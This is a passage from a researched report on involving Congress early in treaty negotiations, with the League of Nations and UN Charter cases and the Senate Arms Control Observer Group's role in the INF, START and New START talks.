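# Involving Congress in treaty negotiations before the vote, from arms control and trade to AI

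## What does Congress approve, and why involve it before the text is settled?

In the United States, the president negotiates with foreign governments, and Congress, or one chamber of it, approves many of the resulting agreements. The president usually asks for a vote only after negotiators have settled and signed a text. Occasionally, senators, representatives or their staff have had a formal part in the talks while the text was still open, which this report calls early involvement. This happened with the United Nations Charter, nuclear arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and negotiations on climate and trade. The usual hope was that people who had followed or shaped an agreement would later vote for it. Whether to involve Congress early became a question again in 2026, when the United States and China announced talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI after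 their September summit.

Whether early involvement can help depends first on who has to say yes.

### Three routes to an agreement

Under international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word only for agreements made under Article II of the Constitution. The president makes these "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", and two-thirds of the senators present must concur. The House of Representatives has no vote. If all 100 senators are present, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block the agreement.

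A congressional-executive agreement takes ordinary majorities in both chambers instead of two-thirds of the Senate. According to *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, Congress can pass a law in advance that allows the executive branch to conclude agreements of a certain type, approve a finished agreement afterwards, or do both by authorising the talks and later voting on the text. Trade agreements are usually congressional-executive agreements. So was one of the first limits on nuclear missiles, the Interim Agreement of 1972 with the Soviet Union, which Congress approved by joint resolution. In the Senate, the number of votes needed can be close to two-thirds, because ending a filibuster on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes unless the law sets a faster procedure.

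The third route involves no vote. The president concludes an executive agreement based on presidential powers under the Constitution or on a treaty the Senate approved earlier. Lawyers often use "executive agreement" more broadly, for any agreement that does not go to the Senate as a treaty, including congressional-executive agreements. Governments also make political commitments, which, unlike agreements made by these three routes, are not legally binding. Presidents claim the right to make these commitments without asking Congress, but Congress has sometimes objected. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, for example, required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, whether or not it was binding.

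Treaties are the best known of these instruments, but they have made up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to scholarship cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Congress's preference is one of eight factors the State Department weighs when it chooses the form of an agreement. Arms control is the main exception in military affairs. Congress has required by law that these agreements be treaties or be authorized by legislation, and the Senate has insisted on the treaty form for most of them.

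An agreement that fails as a treaty can still succeed by another route. In the 1930s the Senate rejected a treaty with Canada on a St. Lawrence waterway, and Congress later approved the St. Lawrence Seaway by ordinary legislation. The choice of route also affects whom negotiators should consult early. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so the most important people to consult are the senators whose votes could decide whether it reaches that threshold. A congressional-executive agreement also needs the House's approval, so consulting only the Senate Foreign Relations Committee is not enough.

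### From instructions to ratification

A treaty passes through a fairly fixed series of steps. The Congressional Research Service describes them all in *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a long study for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and gives the current floor procedure in *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

1. The president chooses the negotiators, gives them "full powers" (a document that authorises them to represent the country) and issues instructions. No vote of Congress has to come first, although Congress sometimes proposes a negotiation by resolution.
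2. The negotiators agree on a text and sign it. Signature does not yet bind the United States to the treaty's terms. It does create a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.
3. The president sends the text to the Senate with a letter and a detailed analysis. Long delays are possible here, and a few signed treaties never arrive.
4. The Foreign Relations Committee takes the treaty up, usually with a hearing. It may report the treaty favourably, unfavourably or without recommendation, or it may do nothing.
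5. The full Senate debates a "resolution of ratification", which despite its name only gives the Senate's advice and consent. Senators attach conditions by simple majority and then vote on the resolution, conditions included. This last vote needs two-thirds.
6. The president ratifies the treaty by signing a formal instrument, and the governments exchange or deposit their instruments. The president may also decline to ratify.

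Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement differently from a treaty. If the president needs approval of a finished text, both chambers vote on a bill, which often includes the changes in domestic law needed to carry out the agreement. If Congress gave its authority in advance, it may never vote on the text.

The conditions of consent in step 5 come in several kinds. An amendment changes the wording of the treaty, so the other party has to agree to it. A reservation changes U.S. obligations, with or without new wording, and also needs the other party's acceptance. An understanding states how the Senate reads a clause, and a declaration records a position on a related policy matter. The label matters less than whom the condition binds. In *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, Ericson (1988) advised senators above all to make clear whether a condition bound only the president or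 the Soviet Union as well.

Ericson counted close to 300 treaties since 1794 in which the Senate had insisted on some change, although it approves the great majority as written. A simple majority can add a condition, so senators who dislike a treaty can help add terms that the president or the foreign government will not accept. President Taft gave up an arbitration agreement because of the Senate's conditions, and tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil in the 1960s never entered into force for similar reasons.

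The Senate rarely rejects a treaty outright. Between the defeat of the Versailles treaty in 1920 and the end of the century, it definitively rejected only three. Other treaties lost a vote but technically remained pending, including the nuclear test ban in 1999, and more never came to a vote. A treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can remain in committee for decades.

Nearly all senators begin work on a treaty at step 3, after it has been signed, although the committee's leaders may have had earlier briefings. The Congressional Research Service called this a "request for consent without opportunity for advice" and described how an administration can then press senators to approve the text. It can present the treaty as vital to relations with the other country, or as a package so delicate that any change would destroy it, or it can submit the text just before an international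 deadline. In practice, senators then choose between accepting the treaty unchanged and blocking it. The choice is starker with a treaty among many countries, since nobody wants to reopen a bargain that took years.

The drafters of the Constitution seem to have intended the Senate to be involved before a treaty's text was settled. In their day a sovereign was more or less obliged to ratify any treaty an ambassador signed in line with the sovereign's instructions, so a Senate that waited for the finished text would have had no real power. The first Senate had only 26 members and could plausibly act as a council, and President Washington tried to use it as one. In 1792 he submitted his proposed instructions for commerce talks with Spain to the Senate, which promised in advance to consent to any treaty that conformed to them.

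Washington gave up the practice because, in Ericson's account, the Senate put off hard questions for study and held up the talks, and he feared that close involvement would give away bargaining positions. By the time of the 1794 Jay Treaty with Britain, he was submitting a finished text. The Senate consented only on condition that a clause restricting American trade with the West Indies be removed. Britain agreed, and the pattern of late and conditional consent has held since.

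### How early involvement might change a vote

Senators who follow a negotiation for months have time to learn the subject. Arms and trade agreements are technical, and a senator who first sees one in committee depends on whoever explains it first. Senators who watched the talks also know which better terms the negotiators sought and could not get. This matters for the vote because the alternative to the treaty is usually no treaty, while critics can compare it with an ideal one.

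Members can also change the text to remove an objection before the vote. While the North Atlantic Treaty was under negotiation in 1948 and 1949, the executive branch consulted the Foreign Relations Committee frequently, and the committee suggested specific language. With the Panama Canal treaties of 1977, the changes came after signing. President Carter and General Torrijos signed the treaties in September. After hearings in Congress exposed doubts about American rights under the treaty on the canal's neutrality, the two met again in October and issued a statement clarifying those rights. The leaders of both parties in the Senate led delegations to Panama to discuss changes, and the Senate wrote the statement into the treaty as two amendments. This worked, but Panama had to agree to new terms after its leader had signed the treaties.

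Early involvement also gives members of Congress a stake in the treaty. A senator who sat on the delegation or signed the document would find it awkward to denounce the result. Taking part may also change senators' minds, since people who have had to weigh their own demands against the other side's refusals may conclude that they asked for too much. Labour negotiators know the technique. Robert Putnam, whose work is discussed below, quotes two scholars who describe how the chief negotiator arranges matters so that the people he represents "will persuade themselves".

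The last effect is on the negotiators, who can avoid terms that will fail in the Senate if they hear about them early. An episode over Antarctica shows what a clear warning can do, even though it came after signature. In 1988 governments adopted a convention to regulate mining there. Congress passed a joint resolution objecting that the convention might encourage commercial exploitation and urging the executive branch to seek full environmental protection instead. The resolution added that the president should not submit the convention until agreements on such protection were in force. A new protocol followed in 1991, and the Senate approved it the next year. If American negotiators had known in 1987 what Congress would say, they might have avoided negotiating the mining convention.

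These effects require different arrangements. To learn about the treaty, Congress needs only access and time, and staff can do much of the work. To change the text, members must speak up before positions are fixed, and someone on the delegation must have a reason to listen. For Congress to share responsibility for the outcome, members whom their colleagues trust must be visibly associated with it. A single hearing can be enough to give a warning.

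### Putnam's two-level game

A legislature affects the bargaining abroad as well as the vote at home. In the standard account, *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes a national leader in an international negotiation as playing at two tables at once. The leader needs a deal that succeeds both with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, parties, agencies and interest groups at the domestic table.

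Putnam's central concept, the win-set, is the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Putnam uses "ratification" for any kind of domestic approval, formal or informal, which is much broader than the legal act the president performs.

Suppose country A is to pay country B a yearly sum. A's legislature would approve anything up to 60 million, and B's would approve anything from 40 million upward, so any figure between 40 and 60 million would pass in both. If B then required a two-thirds vote instead of a bare majority, the lowest sum its legislature would accept might rise to 50 million. B could truthfully say that it cannot accept less, so its smaller win-set (the range of deals its legislature would approve) would make it a stronger bargainer. But if B required unanimity and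 its minimum rose to 65 million, no sum would pass in both legislatures.

The two-thirds rule both helps and hurts American negotiators. They can say they would accept a proposal but could never get it through the Senate. In the Panama talks, the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. But the rule also makes other governments warier, because the United States may fail to deliver what its president promised in good faith. Putnam calls such a failure "involuntary defection," to distinguish it from cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress refused to go along.

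A foreign government that doubts whether the Senate will approve a treaty has reason to ask for more in return, or to hold back its best offer. Involving a legislator in the talks can reduce that doubt. Before the 1978 economic summit at Bonn, President Carter sent Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to see the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who wanted the United States to lift its controls on oil prices. Byrd's visit and Carter's own long talk with Schmidt convinced the chancellor that immediate decontrol was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible. A negotiator can hardly do better than to convince the other side that the deal on the table will pass but that one slightly better for them will not.

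Involving legislators early is supposed to widen the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, but a negotiator gains bargaining advantage when that range is narrow. Putnam noted that consultations meant to soften up one's own side can undermine a negotiator's tough image abroad, and that rallying opinion behind a tough position can make a later compromise impossible to sell. The senators who are most useful in bargaining are those known to be hard to please, and their final votes are also the least certain.

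### Reasons it might fail

Access to the talks can help people who want to stop the agreement. An opponent who has followed the negotiations knows which concessions came last and which clauses the delegation disliked, and can use that in committee or give it to the press. Putnam observed that publicity tends to draw in groups who do not much mind if there is no agreement, which shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified. This is one reason diplomats value secrecy, and President Washington had a similar worry in the 1790s. Opponents whose support matters enough to earn them a seat at the talks may also withhold that support to get more in return.

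Another danger is that early demands become fixed. When constituents at home want different things, binding instructions can rule out a deal that both countries would have approved. If each interested group sets the position on its own issue, Putnam expects a package that no foreign government will accept.

Meeting an early objection does not guarantee the vote either. In December 1979, with the Convention on the Law of the Sea still under negotiation, several senators listed its faults on the floor and called their remarks "instructions" to the executive branch. President Reagan declined to support the finished convention in 1982. A 1994 agreement changed many of the provisions that Americans had objected to, and President Clinton sent the convention and the agreement to the Senate. Both were still pending there at the end of 2000, and some in Congress still thought them flawed. The senators'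 objections may never have been the full reason for their opposition, or the Senate of the 1990s may have been a different body from the one that had given the instructions.

The other doubt is whether a success shows that early involvement helped. If the members who join a delegation mostly favour the agreement already, their later votes for it are no evidence that joining made a difference. Some senators have refused to join on principle, because they would have to judge a document they had helped to write, and others may refuse because they do not want to be answerable for it. Selection can also make early involvement look less effective than it is, because a president who expects easy approval has little reason to consult Congress, and so consultation may be concentrated in the hard cases. The useful evidence is therefore whether any doubters took part and whether they changed their positions.

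### Versailles and San Francisco

The argument for early involvement relies heavily on one pair of cases. In 1919 President Wilson went to Paris to negotiate the peace with Germany and took no senator with him. The Republicans had just won control of Congress, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was an old adversary of his. Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* goes further and says the team included no Republicans, though historians usually count the retired diplomat Henry White as one.

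The treaty Wilson brought back contained the Covenant of the League of Nations, whose members were to defend one another against attack. According to the Wilson Center, senators objected that this bypassed Congress's power to declare war, and Lodge offered fourteen reservations. Wilson rejected them and toured the country to rally support, but suffered a stroke. The Senate voted the treaty down by 38 to 53 in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when the vote of 49 to 35 in favour fell seven short of two-thirds.

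Later presidents learned to involve senators in negotiations. President Harding did so as early as 1921, when he made Senator Lodge a delegate to the naval arms conference he had called.

Franklin Roosevelt, who had campaigned for the League as a vice-presidential candidate in 1920, went further. In May 1942 his administration invited Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Republican senator Warren Austin to join the committee planning the postwar order. The State Department showed members of Congress a draft charter in early 1943. That autumn the House and then the Senate passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation, and by 1944 a bipartisan group of eight members was meeting weekly. The members' views informed the administration's talks with its allies and shaped the outline that the great powers agreed at Dumbarton Oaks that year,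 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*. When the founding conference opened at San Francisco in April 1945, four of the eight American delegates sat in Congress: Connally, the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg, and a representative from each party. All four signed the Charter, which the Senate approved by 89 to 2 on 28 July.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes a good part of the contrast to Roosevelt's consultations, but a great deal else had also changed.

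The Charter also differed from the Versailles treaty in content. The treaty joined the League to a peace settlement that some Americans opposed as too harsh on Germany and others as too lenient, while the Charter was not tied to a peace settlement. The Charter also gave the United States a veto in the Security Council, which largely answered the fear of 1919 that an international body could draw the country into a war. Congress may deserve some credit for the Charter's terms, but Roosevelt and the other great powers' leaders had their own reasons to want a veto.

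The politics were easier too. A second world war had discredited the idea that America could stay out, and many senators and much of the public were enthusiastic about the new organisation. Wilson had needed many votes from a party that had just beaten him. President Truman, who took office when Roosevelt died two weeks before the conference, had been a senator until that January and had a friendly majority in the Senate. *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945), a report in New Zealand's Southland Times, gives the party breakdown. With 91 senators voting, approval took 61 votes. Fifty-three Democrats and one Progressive voted yes, so by a rough calculation the Charter needed seven Republicans, and it got 35 of the 37 who voted. Vandenberg's place on the delegation may well have helped turn a comfortable win into a near-unanimous one, but the Charter would very probably have won seven Republican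 votes without him.

Versailles is also weaker evidence for involving Congress early than it looks. In March 1920, 49 senators voted for the treaty with reservations attached and 35 voted against. Many of the 35 were Democrats who followed Wilson in refusing that version, and it could have passed if a few of them had voted for it. Taking Lodge to Paris might have produced a text that needed fewer reservations, but even without him, Wilson could probably have had a treaty in 1920 by accepting the reservations.

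## How did the Senate Arms Control Observer Group work?

In January 1985 the Senate set up the Arms Control Observer Group, a bipartisan group of senators, to follow arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its members could visit the American delegation, question the negotiators and meet Soviet officials, but they had no power to negotiate. The group became the National Security Working Group in 1999.

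### The treaties that stalled

The founders had in mind three treaties that presidents had signed but the Senate had not approved when the group began work in 1985. In 1974 President Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. President Ford signed a companion treaty in 1976 on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. President Carter signed SALT II, which capped each country's long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979.

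The Senate had not voted any of them down either. The Congressional Research Service (2015) counted about 20 agreements over 60 years that affected American weapons or military activities, and the Senate rejected only one, the comprehensive test ban. A passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* describes three other cases in which the Senate held no vote on a treaty it would probably have rejected. American negotiators changed the text to meet the Senate's concerns in only one of those three cases.

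The two test treaties stalled partly because later presidents did not press for them. Carter wanted a complete test ban, and Reagan doubted that anyone could verify the limits. The Senate's *Executive Calendar* (Hackett, 1988) still listed the 1976 treaty as pending business in May 1988. The Senate approved both treaties in 1990, after negotiators added new verification protocols.

SALT II lacked the votes in the Senate even though President Carter pressed hard for it. In 1979, Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* counted 20 senators firmly against the treaty, ten probably against and 20 undecided. On those figures, the treaty needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators to pass. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat who broadly favoured the treaty, said he would oppose it unless he was sure that the United States could detect Soviet violations. The CIA had just lost the bases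 in Iran from which it monitored Soviet missile tests. Later, 19 senators signed a letter expressing serious concerns about the treaty. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Carter administration pulled the treaty back from the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

Congress had some access to the SALT II talks. The Carter administration named senators and representatives as advisers to the delegation, and some of them went to Geneva, heard from the negotiators and sat in on meetings with the Soviet side. But the arrangement was loose, and some of the most prominent contact came late. In the summer of 1979, after the treaty was signed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd led a delegation to the Soviet Union to discuss it with Leonid Brezhnev, according to Brumage's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

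Byrd concluded from this that the members of the Foreign Relations Committee became experts on each treaty while the rest of the Senate began to learn about it only after the negotiators had finished. The committee had fewer than 20 members, and a treaty could need 67 votes. The main history of the group, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, quotes the founders' complaint that the Senate had followed arms talks "only sporadically". They wanted regular involvement that extended beyond one committee. This diagnosis fits SALT II, where senators like Glenn had specific doubts that someone might have answered earlier. It explains less about the two test treaties, which needed a president willing to push for them.

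### Who joined

On 3 January 1985, the opening day of a new Congress, the Senate unanimously adopted a resolution on arms control from Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Byrd, now the minority leader. The Soviet Union had walked out of the Geneva missile talks in late 1983, and Secretary of State George Shultz was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to arrange new talks. The resolution supported that meeting and asked the two Senate leaders to appoint a team of observers for any negotiations that followed.

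They announced the names the next day. The Office of Senator Bob Dole's *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985) lists ten senators, five from each party:

- Republicans: Ted Stevens of Alaska (chairman), Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, Barry Goldwater of Arizona, Richard Lugar of Indiana and Don Nickles of Oklahoma.
- Democrats: Sam Nunn of Georgia (co-chairman), Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island, Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts and Albert Gore of Tennessee.

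Dole and Byrd, or people they designated, were members ex officio, which brings the total to twelve. A later account by the Federation of American Scientists also gives twelve members, but it has four co-chairs and lists John Warner of Virginia where the January 1985 press release lists Goldwater. The leaders may have changed the arrangement soon after announcing it, and Warner may have replaced Goldwater.

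The choice of members was shrewd. Lugar chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and Goldwater chaired Armed Services, and Pell and Nunn were the senior Democrats on the same two committees. Any arms treaty would have to get past these four. The group also included a real sceptic, Wallop, and ranged from Kennedy on the left to Goldwater on the right. This mix could tell the negotiators more about where opposition would come from than a group only of arms control supporters, though it was less comfortable for them.

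The group's membership changed over the years. The Senate reauthorized it in 1987, and the Congressional Record's *Arms Control* index for that year lists Republicans Dan Quayle and Arlen Specter among the appointments. When the treaty on medium-range missiles reached the Senate in 1988, Quayle asked the chief American negotiator the toughest questions, while Specter sided with the president in a dispute over who may reinterpret a treaty. The House, which does not vote on treaties, also had observers, according to the 1985 index.

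### What the members did

The group's members were to consult with and advise the American negotiating teams, and to monitor the talks and report on them to the Senate. Nunn said the aim was for the Senate to carry out the "advice" half of its constitutional role as well as the "consent" half. Byrd wanted negotiators to hear senators' informal reactions before making final decisions on particular issues.

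Shultz and Gromyko agreed to open new talks at a meeting in January 1985, which the observers did not attend. A delegation from the group was in Geneva from 9 to 12 March for the start of the talks. Members were to take turns as observers on the official American delegation. Stevens and Nunn would decide the order and settle the practical details with the administration. Rotation spread the travel among busy senators, but it also meant that a senator might see only one stage of a long negotiation.

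In Geneva the senators met privately with the American negotiators, asked questions and gave their views. These meetings were valuable partly because the two governments had agreed to keep the talks confidential, so a senator who wanted to know what had happened had to ask someone in the delegation. The Los Angeles Times' *Geneva Talks Continue on Strategic Weapons*, for example, could report only that the teams on long-range weapons had met for two and a half hours. John Tower, who led the American team on long-range weapons, had been a senator until that January, which must have made these conversations easier.

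Members could also meet the Soviet delegates informally. They could not bargain, but they could judge for themselves whether the Soviets were serious. In May 1986 Stevens said publicly that Soviet negotiators had less flexibility than the Americans and that nobody could tell who was "calling the tune" on arms control in Moscow. Gore was more hopeful. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Expect Summit in '86, Possibly in California* reported that he saw at least a meaningful dialogue on medium-range weapons, because Moscow had stopped tying them to American research on missile defence.

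The founders also expected that if the talks failed, members would help explain why to other senators and the public. A president who walked away from a bad deal would then have both Democrats and Republicans to vouch for his decision. In its 1985 report, the group promised broad support for the administration's efforts and as much patience as a sound agreement required. Soviet officials who read it would have had no reason to expect the Senate to push Reagan into a quick deal.

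Much of the work took place away from the talks. The group held regular closed briefings for senators and their staff, and some staff members could read related classified papers. The briefings covered earlier treaties, compliance, missile defence, and how limits on defences affected the number of offensive missiles each side wanted. Senators had many other responsibilities and could hardly have kept up with this material without staff who also had access to it.

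Over time the group followed more than the two famous missile treaties. *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) lists talks on conventional forces in Europe, chemical weapons, missile defence and space, and confidence-building measures. It credits the organisers with taking care that senators felt negotiators took their concerns seriously. It adds that no vote was imminent, so members had time to learn before being asked to commit themselves.

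The Senate had other ways to question negotiators during a negotiation, but they were haphazard. In March 1982, for example, the Foreign Relations Committee questioned Paul Nitze about the medium-range missile talks, in open and closed sessions, at a hearing on his nomination as ambassador. According to the Congressional Research Service, he had already led the American delegation for six months. The committee was able to question him because his rank required Senate confirmation, and it could not count on another such opportunity.

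### How useful was it to the INF negotiators?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, was the first treaty to test the arrangement. It required the two countries to destroy some 2,611 missiles and banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles.

A member of the American delegation wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the delegates knew earlier treaties had failed in the Senate, so they kept a core group of well-informed senators engaged throughout the talks. But the process "didn't lend itself to casual congressional engagement", and it often seemed to be making no progress until the final stage. Members of Congress became more interested when a treaty was in sight and an election year was approaching.

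Maynard Glitman, the head of the delegation, described the negotiations in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). The negotiators put brackets around any wording they had not agreed on. Near the end about 120 brackets remained, and many were linked, so settling one problem might remove ten. Verification took up much of the time. The Americans kept closing loopholes in their own inspection proposals and then finding others. A senator who visited for two days during this work would have seen little happen and would have needed a lot of background to understand it. So the core group could learn about the treaty early, but most other senators still learned about it late, which was the problem Byrd had wanted to solve.

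Glitman often had Congress in mind even when no senator was present. In one of the last disputes, Soviet negotiators wanted the right to open any container large enough to hold the smallest stage of the American Pershing missile, but would not give American inspectors the same right for the smallest stage of the Soviet SS-20. Glitman did not think Congress would like a treaty with unequal inspection rights, so he held out until the Soviet side gave way. Any negotiator could have guessed how senators would react, even without an observer group.

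Another episode concerned a single word in the treaty's clause against circumvention. The negotiators had taken the clause from the earlier SALT text, partly because Congress was used to it. The Americans wanted to be sure it would not interfere with their weapons cooperation with allies such as Britain. Late in the talks, a visiting American official offered to add the word "undertakings". Glitman thought this was dangerously vague, because it might cover even a casual conversation with an ally about a new missile. He could not get the word removed, so he asked his interpreter for a Russian equivalent that meant something very formal. The interpreter found an archaic one, and the Soviet side eventually accepted it. Senators asked about "undertakings" several times at the hearings. Afterwards, one senator who had seen the transcripts of the talks told Glitman that he understood what Glitman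 had done and why.

Despite senators' early access, the administration faced a difficult five-month Senate review after the treaty was signed. According to The Foreign Service Journal, senators sent hundreds of questions in dozens of packages, and some of the difficulty was political because Democrats wanted the treaty but did not want Republicans to get all the credit in an election year. Nunn, the group's original co-chairman and by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, argued that flaws in the wording, including a double negative, would allow the Soviet Union to make a key part of the SS-20. The delegation disputed this at length but returned to Geneva and changed the point to his satisfaction, after which he supported the treaty.

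The delegation member thought the objection was largely tactical, but others took the Senate's questions more seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that the Senate's examination had found flaws the administration had missed. Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister in Geneva to settle questions from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which delayed the final debate by several days. The following month, a senator said in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (1988) that the Senate's questions had improved the treaty and that negotiators had gone back to do work "left undone". If so, that work could have been done before the signing, and one of the observers' purposes was to find such problems in time. Senators may simply read a finished text more closely than a draft full of brackets.

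### The ABM Treaty and the negotiating record

One of the most serious disputes over INF grew out of an older treaty. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited defences against long-range missiles and banned the development and testing of space-based systems. In 1983 Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that critics called "Star Wars". Some of its ideas, such as lasers in space, would eventually need tests that the treaty seemed to forbid.

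In October 1985 the administration announced a broader reading. It argued that the ban on developing and testing space-based systems covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972, so tests of newer kinds were legal. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had studied the negotiating record (drafts, cables and minutes from the talks) and concluded that the Soviet Union had never clearly accepted a ban on future technologies. After protests at home and from allies, the administration said it would keep the research programme within the stricter reading for the time being, but it still maintained that the broader one was legally correct.

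Many senators were more alarmed by how the broader reading was justified than by the reading itself. The Senate had approved the treaty as officials explained it in 1972, and had never been given most of the negotiating record, which was secret. If a later president could use that record to give the treaty another meaning, senators could not be sure what they were approving when they voted. Defenders of the broader reading replied that a treaty is a contract between countries, so the United States should not have to obey a restriction that the Soviet Union had never accepted, whatever American officials had told the Senate.

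Nunn reviewed the evidence himself and, in March 1987, gave a series of speeches on what the Senate had heard in 1972, how the two countries had behaved since, and what the negotiators had said to each other. In May he put a longer analysis of the treaty's interpretation into the Congressional Record, where it fills 24 pages. He concluded that the evidence supported the stricter reading. This was unusual work for a senator, since the record was long, classified and often unclear, and it showed that a member with enough expertise and staff could analyze such material.

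Because of the dispute, the Senate demanded the entire negotiating record of the INF Treaty, so that no future administration could surprise it with something from the files. Compiling the record took a long time, and the delegation member who wrote in The Foreign Service Journal doubted that any senator ever reviewed it, though Glitman's story about "undertakings" suggests that at least one had looked at part of it. Even with the full record, the Senate still needed someone who could read it properly.

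Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee also added a condition about interpretation to the resolution of ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Byrd, again majority leader, sponsored the version that passed, and 20 Republicans backed it. It required the United States to follow the understanding of the treaty that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent, as shown by the treaty's text and the administration's authoritative statements to the Senate. A president could adopt a different interpretation only with an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new agreement.

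Specter led the opposition to this condition, although he belonged to the observer group. He argued that it violated both the Constitution and international law, and the Senate defeated his two amendments by 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. Pete Wilson, a California Republican, worried that the United States might be bound by an interpretation that did not bind the Soviet Union. Reagan welcomed the Senate's approval of the treaty but said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that he still had doubts about whether the provisions on interpretation were constitutional.

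The condition bound the president but did not change Soviet obligations, so it did not reopen the treaty. Under it, the administration's statements counted if officials made them to the Senate while seeking its consent. A negotiator's private remark to a visiting senator two years earlier would carry much less weight, even if it had helped persuade the senator. Observers who relied on an assurance they had heard in Geneva would have been wise to get an official to repeat it at a hearing.

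### How the members voted

The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, two days before Reagan arrived in Moscow for a summit with Gorbachev. Reagan invited Byrd and Dole, who had founded the observer group together, to join him there for the exchange of ratification documents. Annenberg Classroom credits the group with the treaty's "easy approval", and the margin surprised even optimistic supporters, who had expected about ten votes against. But the five months before the vote were difficult. Near the end, Byrd accused some Republicans of holding up the treaty with "Mickey Mouse amendments", and Wilson called this a temper tantrum.

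The Senate approved the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) by 93 votes to 6 on 1 October 1992. The treaty reduced the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons by about 40 percent, according to *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Bush, 1992). The Soviet Union had dissolved after signing START in July 1991, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over its part in the treaty.

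The Los Angeles Times listed Wallop among the five senators who voted against the INF Treaty, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) lists him among the six who voted against START. This contradicts the Federation of American Scientists' claim that every original member of the group voted for the INF Treaty and that all the senators in the group voted for START.

| Original members named in January 1985 | INF Treaty, 1988 | START, 1992 |
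|---|---|---|
| Wallop | No | No |
| Goldwater | Had left the Senate | Had left the Senate |
| Gore | Not among the five who voted no | Did not vote |
| Stevens, Nunn, Lugar, Pell, Kennedy, Moynihan, Nickles | Not among the five who voted no | Yes |

Two senators missed the INF vote, so at least six of the eight other original members still in the Senate voted for the treaty. Seven of the original ten voted for START. Gore missed that vote while running for vice president. Dole and Byrd, the ex officio members, also voted for START, as did Warner, whom the Federation lists as an original member, and Specter, who had joined later.

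Wallop's opposition was well informed. Four days before the final INF vote, he proposed an amendment to stop either country from making missile stages that looked like those of a banned missile or could replace them. Nunn had raised a similar worry about the SS-20. The Senate set the amendment aside by 68 votes to 26, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Nunn got a change on the point that troubled him and supported the treaty. Wallop voted against it, though he might well have done so even with a change, since he also opposed START four years later.

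Three senators outside the original group, Jesse Helms, Ernest Hollings and Steve Symms, also opposed both treaties. In October 1985, Symms had warned Reagan in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* (Symms 1985) that no new arms treaty could win two-thirds of the Senate until the Soviet Union stopped violating the old ones. He badly misjudged how his colleagues would vote.

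## What did the National Security Working Group do in the New START talks?

The National Security Working Group, formerly the Arms Control Observer Group, followed the talks on New START, the 2010 treaty that cut American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its senators heard briefings for about nine months before the presidents signed the treaty. One of its leaders, the Arizona Republican Jon Kyl, was also the treaty's most important critic. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, a much narrower margin than for the treaties of 1988 and 1992.

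### A new name and a quiet decade

The Senate renamed the group on 25 March 1999 by adopting, without objection, a resolution that Majority Leader Trent Lott, a Mississippi Republican, had submitted the same day. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), made the members official observers on the American delegation to any talks on conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them, missile defences or export controls. It encouraged members to consult foreign legislators, especially in the Russian parliament, and barred them from investigating espionage. It raised the group's spending limit from $380,000 to $500,000.

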